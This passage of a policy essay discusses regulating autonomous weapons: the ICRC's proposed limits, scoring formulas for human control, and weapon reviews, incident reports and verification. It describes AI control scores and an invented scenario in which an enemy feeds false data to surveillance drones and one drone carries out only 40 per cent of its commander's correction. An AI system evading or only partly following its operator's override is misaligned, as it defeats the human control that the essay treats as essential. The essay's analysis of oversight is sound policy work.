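One objection is that the ban doesn't protect people in general. It allows a drone that targets tanks to kill the whole crew, because the drone's target profile describes the tank. This is a good objection to basing the ban on dignity, since the crew have as much dignity as the infantry beside them. But the ban also rests on the limits of what sensors can recognise. Software can identify a tank fairly reliably, but it can't reliably tell whether the man climbing out of it wants to surrender.

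A harder case is a gun that guards a closed border, where fences and mines keep everyone else out and almost anyone who crosses is an enemy soldier. The gun would make few mistakes there, but the people who cross without attacking are mostly defectors and refugees, whom a person would want to spare. A person would usually have time to look, since someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cross 500 metres. The argument from speed, which is strong for missile defence, hardly applies to people on foot.

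The ban would be a real military disadvantage where the enemy jams radio links, because a drone that lost contact couldn't keep hunting infantry. The disadvantage would be greatest for an army short of soldiers. Target lock, which the ban would still allow, reduces it.

It may also be too late to ban these weapons before anyone has them, if the unconfirmed reports of Ukrainian tests in 2024 are true. And states can leave a ban when they feel threatened. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals do, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia announced that they were leaving the treaty that bans those mines.

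### A tank, a bus and a quadcopter

The ICRC's other proposed rule is that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature. Under existing law, an object can be a military target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature, a hill may be one by location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by purpose, and a hotel full of soldiers by use. The chair's December 2025 draft included the ICRC's rule, but the rule was gone by July.

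A tank will almost certainly still be a military object when the drone arrives, whereas a commandeered bus may have returned to civilian use. But the limit isn't sufficient by itself, because the law also requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage at the time. Many towns display an old tank in the main square, and destroying one would normally offer no such advantage.

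The limit would affect some armed forces much more than others. Armed groups own few tanks and travel in pickup trucks, so a drone could search for an army's vehicles but not for theirs. Armies would also have a reason to drive civilian vehicles, which would put civilians in more danger. Supporters can answer that an armed group's trucks could still be attacked, but a person would have to choose each one, because mistakes are most likely with trucks.

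Soldiers drop grenades from quadcopters that hobbyists also buy, so it isn't clear that such a machine is military by nature. A defensive gun that shot down quadcopters automatically might therefore break the rule, although hardly anyone would object to the gun. An exception for uncrewed aircraft that enter a defended zone would work better than a rule that a quadcopter becomes a weapon when someone attaches a grenade, because radar can't detect the grenade.

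The ICRC also wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, this rule would forbid Israel to protect towns with Iron Dome's automatic mode. The ICRC probably means the place where the force takes effect, which for Iron Dome is the sky. The treaty would have to make that clear, because debris from interceptions still falls on homes.

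These are drafting problems, and a few sentences could solve most of them. Leaving the limits out would be a bigger problem. Human Rights Watch complained that the prohibitions in the draft text by the GGE on LAWS largely repeat humanitarian law. For example, the text forbids using LAWS to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon.

### A separate rule for each field of warfare

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, takes a different approach and proposes norms that depend on what the military uses AI for. The paper is about AI agents, programs built on language models that take orders in ordinary language, make plans and use other software to carry them out. It suggests these norms:

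- in intelligence analysis, the program must report how confident it is, flag any conflict with the operator's assessment, keep track of its sources, and defer when the operator overrules it
- in conventional operations, human control must stay above a minimum score
- in cyber operations, the program must have a reliable safe state to fall back on
- in nuclear decisions, states must not use autonomous agents at all

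Specific rules can each address the failure that matters most for one kind of system. A rule requiring source tracking, for example, would suit a program that nominates buildings as targets. An officer who can see that a nomination depends on one old record has a reason to check it.

A weapon's field of warfare is a poor guide to how much control it needs. A ship's gun and a sea mine both belong to conventional naval warfare, but a rule that fits one won't fit the other. The field would need subdivisions based on type of weapon and place of use.

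Many attacks also involve systems from more than one field. If a program at a headquarters labels a vehicle, and a drone then finds and strikes it, the intelligence rule covers the label and the conventional rule covers the drone, but perhaps nobody checks how the drone uses the label. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems: Evaluating the capacity for 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes* (2017) suggests that if an army reconfigures a drone to take targeting instructions from a separate computer, lawyers should review the two together as a new system.

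### One score for every system

A numerical score promises to avoid such boundaries, because the same formula can apply to everything. Nayak and colleagues, who gave Stuxnet 0.44 out of 1, use this one:

Score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. Prediction scores 1 if the user can list the possible targets in advance, and override scores 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Time measures the gap between when the user can see an action and when it becomes irreversible, and a gap of hours scores 1. Audit scores 0 if no record of individual actions survives, and 1 if the state keeps records that an outside body can review.

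The formula is only for cyber weapons, but applying it to two other systems shows a problem with adding its parts together. The scores below are invented.

| System | Understanding | Prediction | Override | Time | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested sea mine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Opaque targeting tool | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

When a navy lays a mine where only enemy warships sail, it knows what will set the mine off. But it can't send a signal to stop the explosion, which also destroys any record. With an AI targeting tool, nobody can explain or predict which targets it will nominate, but officers have hours to reject each one, and outsiders can read the logs.

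The two systems have equal totals but almost nothing in common. The officers can stop any strike but have no idea which ones to stop, so their power to override is worth very little, yet the formula still gives them the full 0.30 for it. The totals would still be equal, at 0.60, if a neutral body recorded the mine's explosions and testers learned enough about the tool to give it 0.2 for understanding and 0.2 for prediction.

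The pass mark is the more attractive part of the scheme because it rises with the danger to civilians. It is 0.28 plus 0.70 times the chance that the most doubtful target is civilian, so the same formula would apply to everyone but set a higher mark in a city than at sea. But a total of 0.50 passes as long as that chance is below about 31 per cent. A tool that nobody understands could therefore pass even if nearly one in three such targets were civilian.

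Nayak and colleagues recognize this problem and give the example of a system with perfect scores for everything except override, where it has 0.60. Its total is 0.88, above the pass mark of 0.875, so they also test each of the five parts separately. The tool then fails on understanding as soon as there is any chance of a civilian target, and the mine fails on override. But any system that passes all five tests also passes the total, so the total doesn't rule out any more systems.

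The scores also depend on who gives them. Nayak and colleagues invented a well-governed defensive system to show that a pass was possible, and gave it 0.91. They report that three separate instances of a language model scored it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875.

Sahoo takes the lowest of six measures as the overall score instead of adding them, so that no strength can make up for a weakness. In the table above, this would give both the mine and the tool a score of zero. Adding the parts means accepting the opaque tool, while taking the lowest means rejecting every weapon that nobody can recall. Requiring a single level of control for all weapons creates much the same dilemma.

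Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes the enemy feeds them false data, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders them to ignore the false target, but one drone makes only 40 per cent of the change she wanted. The score falls to 0.58, and the system restricts the drones to reversible actions. She then resets the drone's assessments, and by the 45th minute the mission is back to normal.

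The overall score depends heavily on the settings. At the low point, Sahoo divides the drone's 40 per cent by a target of 60 per cent, which gives 0.67 for that measure, but the figures before and after that point only make sense with a target of 100 per cent. Using 100 per cent throughout would have given an overall score of 0.40, on the border of a stricter level of restriction. Sahoo also points out that an enemy could exploit the score by feeding in false data to make the drones stop working.

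A navy could still use the separate marks to compare two mines, or to notice that a software update had made a drone less predictable. Combining them into a single number to decide whether a weapon is lawful would be much less useful.

### Who judges what the context requires

In Sahoo's scheme, the agency that buys a system sets some of the thresholds the system has to meet. Critics see a similar problem with the phrase "context-appropriate". They argue that if the state judges the context, nobody can say it used too little control.

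The usual reply is that humanitarian law already depends on words of this kind, such as "feasible" precautions and the "reasonable" commander. The attacker always makes the first judgement because nobody else can, yet few people conclude that the rule of precautions is empty.

The reply is right about the wording. A treaty would leave the matter to the state if it required whatever control the state *considers* appropriate, but not if it just required "appropriate" control. The International Court of Justice drew the same line in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. A treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and the court held that necessity was not purely for the United States to judge. But the United States rejected the judgment, and even a standard that is objective in law can have nobody able to enforce it.

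One reply is that courts, manuals and decades of practice have given "feasible" and "reasonable" a meaning that "context-appropriate" still lacks. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. Its judges assessed proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. By contrast, no court has yet decided how long a drone may search a valley for targets.

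Another case from the same tribunal shows how difficult that would be. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the judges had to decide whether his artillery had shelled the town of Knin unlawfully in 1995. They treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeals judges rejected this standard because the trial judges hadn't explained how they got it from the evidence. A court judging a two-hour limit on a drone would need to know what other armies do and how well the weapon works. Its final ruling might also come 17 years after the attack, as it did in Gotovina's case, and by then the army would have replaced the drone many times.

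The rejoinder seems right about the present. It shows that the words will protect few people until something specifies what they require, but not that a standard has to ignore context.

### What could give the words content

States could start by comparing their answers to the same questions. In 2026 UNIDIR published 43 scenarios for this purpose. They cover land, sea and air, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) suggest in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* that states can use the scenarios to test their own policies and rules of engagement, and to find where their readings of the law differ.

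Two governments that both accept "context-appropriate" control might discover that one would let a drone search a half-empty town for ten minutes and the other for six hours. They could learn this without revealing secrets about real weapons. If most states gave similar answers, military manuals could adopt the common answer, and a state that differed would at least have to explain why.

However, commanders have an easier task in a scenario than in a war because they are told what is going on. Governments may also answer more carefully in Geneva than their officers would at the front. And a collection limited to land, sea and air leaves out cyber weapons.

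Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether each new weapon would be lawful, but not to disclose the result. In 2017 the organization Article 36 proposed combining a broad international duty of human control with a set of questions that every national review would have to answer. Reviewers would ask what besides the intended targets fits the target profile, whether a commander can limit the area and time enough to judge the likely strikes, what information the weapon sends back, and whether the commander can change its settings after launch.

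The questions set no fixed limits, but the answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile would have to be used over a smaller area or for a shorter time. This is a good model of a rule that is both universal and specific, because every state would answer the same questions, but the answers would differ for a mine and a drone.

It would work better if states exchanged the answers. Nayak and colleagues propose that a panel including an independent expert on AI governance examine each autonomous cyber weapon, and that states deposit the reviews with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready. Armies will resist, with some reason, because an enemy who knows a weapon's target profile can build better decoys. States could share their methods and the limits they imposed but keep the sensor settings secret. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for agreed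 limits, because each state applies its own reading of the law.

Common tests would make the reviews easier to compare. One army may now report an error rate from a desert in clear weather and another from a wet forest, and comparing the two is of little use. States could agree on a mix of tractors, lorries, decoys and weather for testing vehicle-hunting drones. A neutral body would have to keep the exact items secret so that developers couldn't train the software to pass, and even then the results would hold only until the next software update.

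Incident reports would add evidence that no test can supply. Sahoo proposes a system like the one in aviation, where airlines and crews report errors so that others can avoid them. Any incident in which the control score fell below 0.6 would lead to a review. The technical details could stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn of the incident, who was responsible and what had changed. International bodies would receive anonymous data.

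But enemies don't have the strong shared interest in each other's drones working properly that airlines have in safe flights. A report could also become evidence in a war crimes trial. Armies are therefore more likely to report to allies or after a delay, and they will probably report near misses more willingly than deaths. Such a system would still have been useful to the American Patriot crews of 2003, whose army had seen the same identification failures in exercises.

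### What an outsider could check

None of this would show whether an army keeps its promises in a particular attack. Inspectors can often recognise an anti-personnel mine by its design, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether the drone chose its own target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

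| Question | What an outsider could find out | What only the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon shut itself down? | Whether a captured one contains a timer or self-destruct device | The setting on that flight |
| Can it target people? | Claims in sales brochures, and sometimes recovered software | The target profile that the crew loaded |
| Did a person choose the target? | Very little from the wreckage | The operating mode, and what the operator saw |
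| What did the attack do? | Place, damage and victims, from satellite pictures and witnesses | The harm that the commander expected |
| Was the commander's judgement careful? | Whether the army has training, reviews and written limits | What she knew when she launched |

The ICRC's ban on targeting people is therefore harder to verify than the mine ban it imitates. It could still have an effect without inspectors, because companies couldn't openly sell such weapons to member states, military lawyers would have to reject them, and soldiers would know that using one was illegal. But if an army secretly changed a setting, outsiders probably wouldn't find out unless somebody talked or the state opened its records.

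A state could make its records more credible without publishing them. After each attack, a computer would turn the record into a short code, called a hash, which would be different if anyone altered even one character of the record. The state would send the code to a neutral body and keep the record. If an inquiry later obtained the record, it could compute the code again and see whether it matched the one the state had sent. It could also compare the codes with known strikes to see whether the state had left any out.

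A matching code proves that nobody has since edited the record, but it doesn't prove that the record was accurate to begin with or show what the commander knew. A treaty could partly address this by requiring her to write down, before each launch, what she expects the weapon to meet and how likely a mistake is. One wrong attack would prove little, because careful people also have bad luck. But if a unit predicted five wrong attacks in a hundred flights and made twenty, an inquiry could conclude that its estimates were far too low without having to establish what anyone was thinking.
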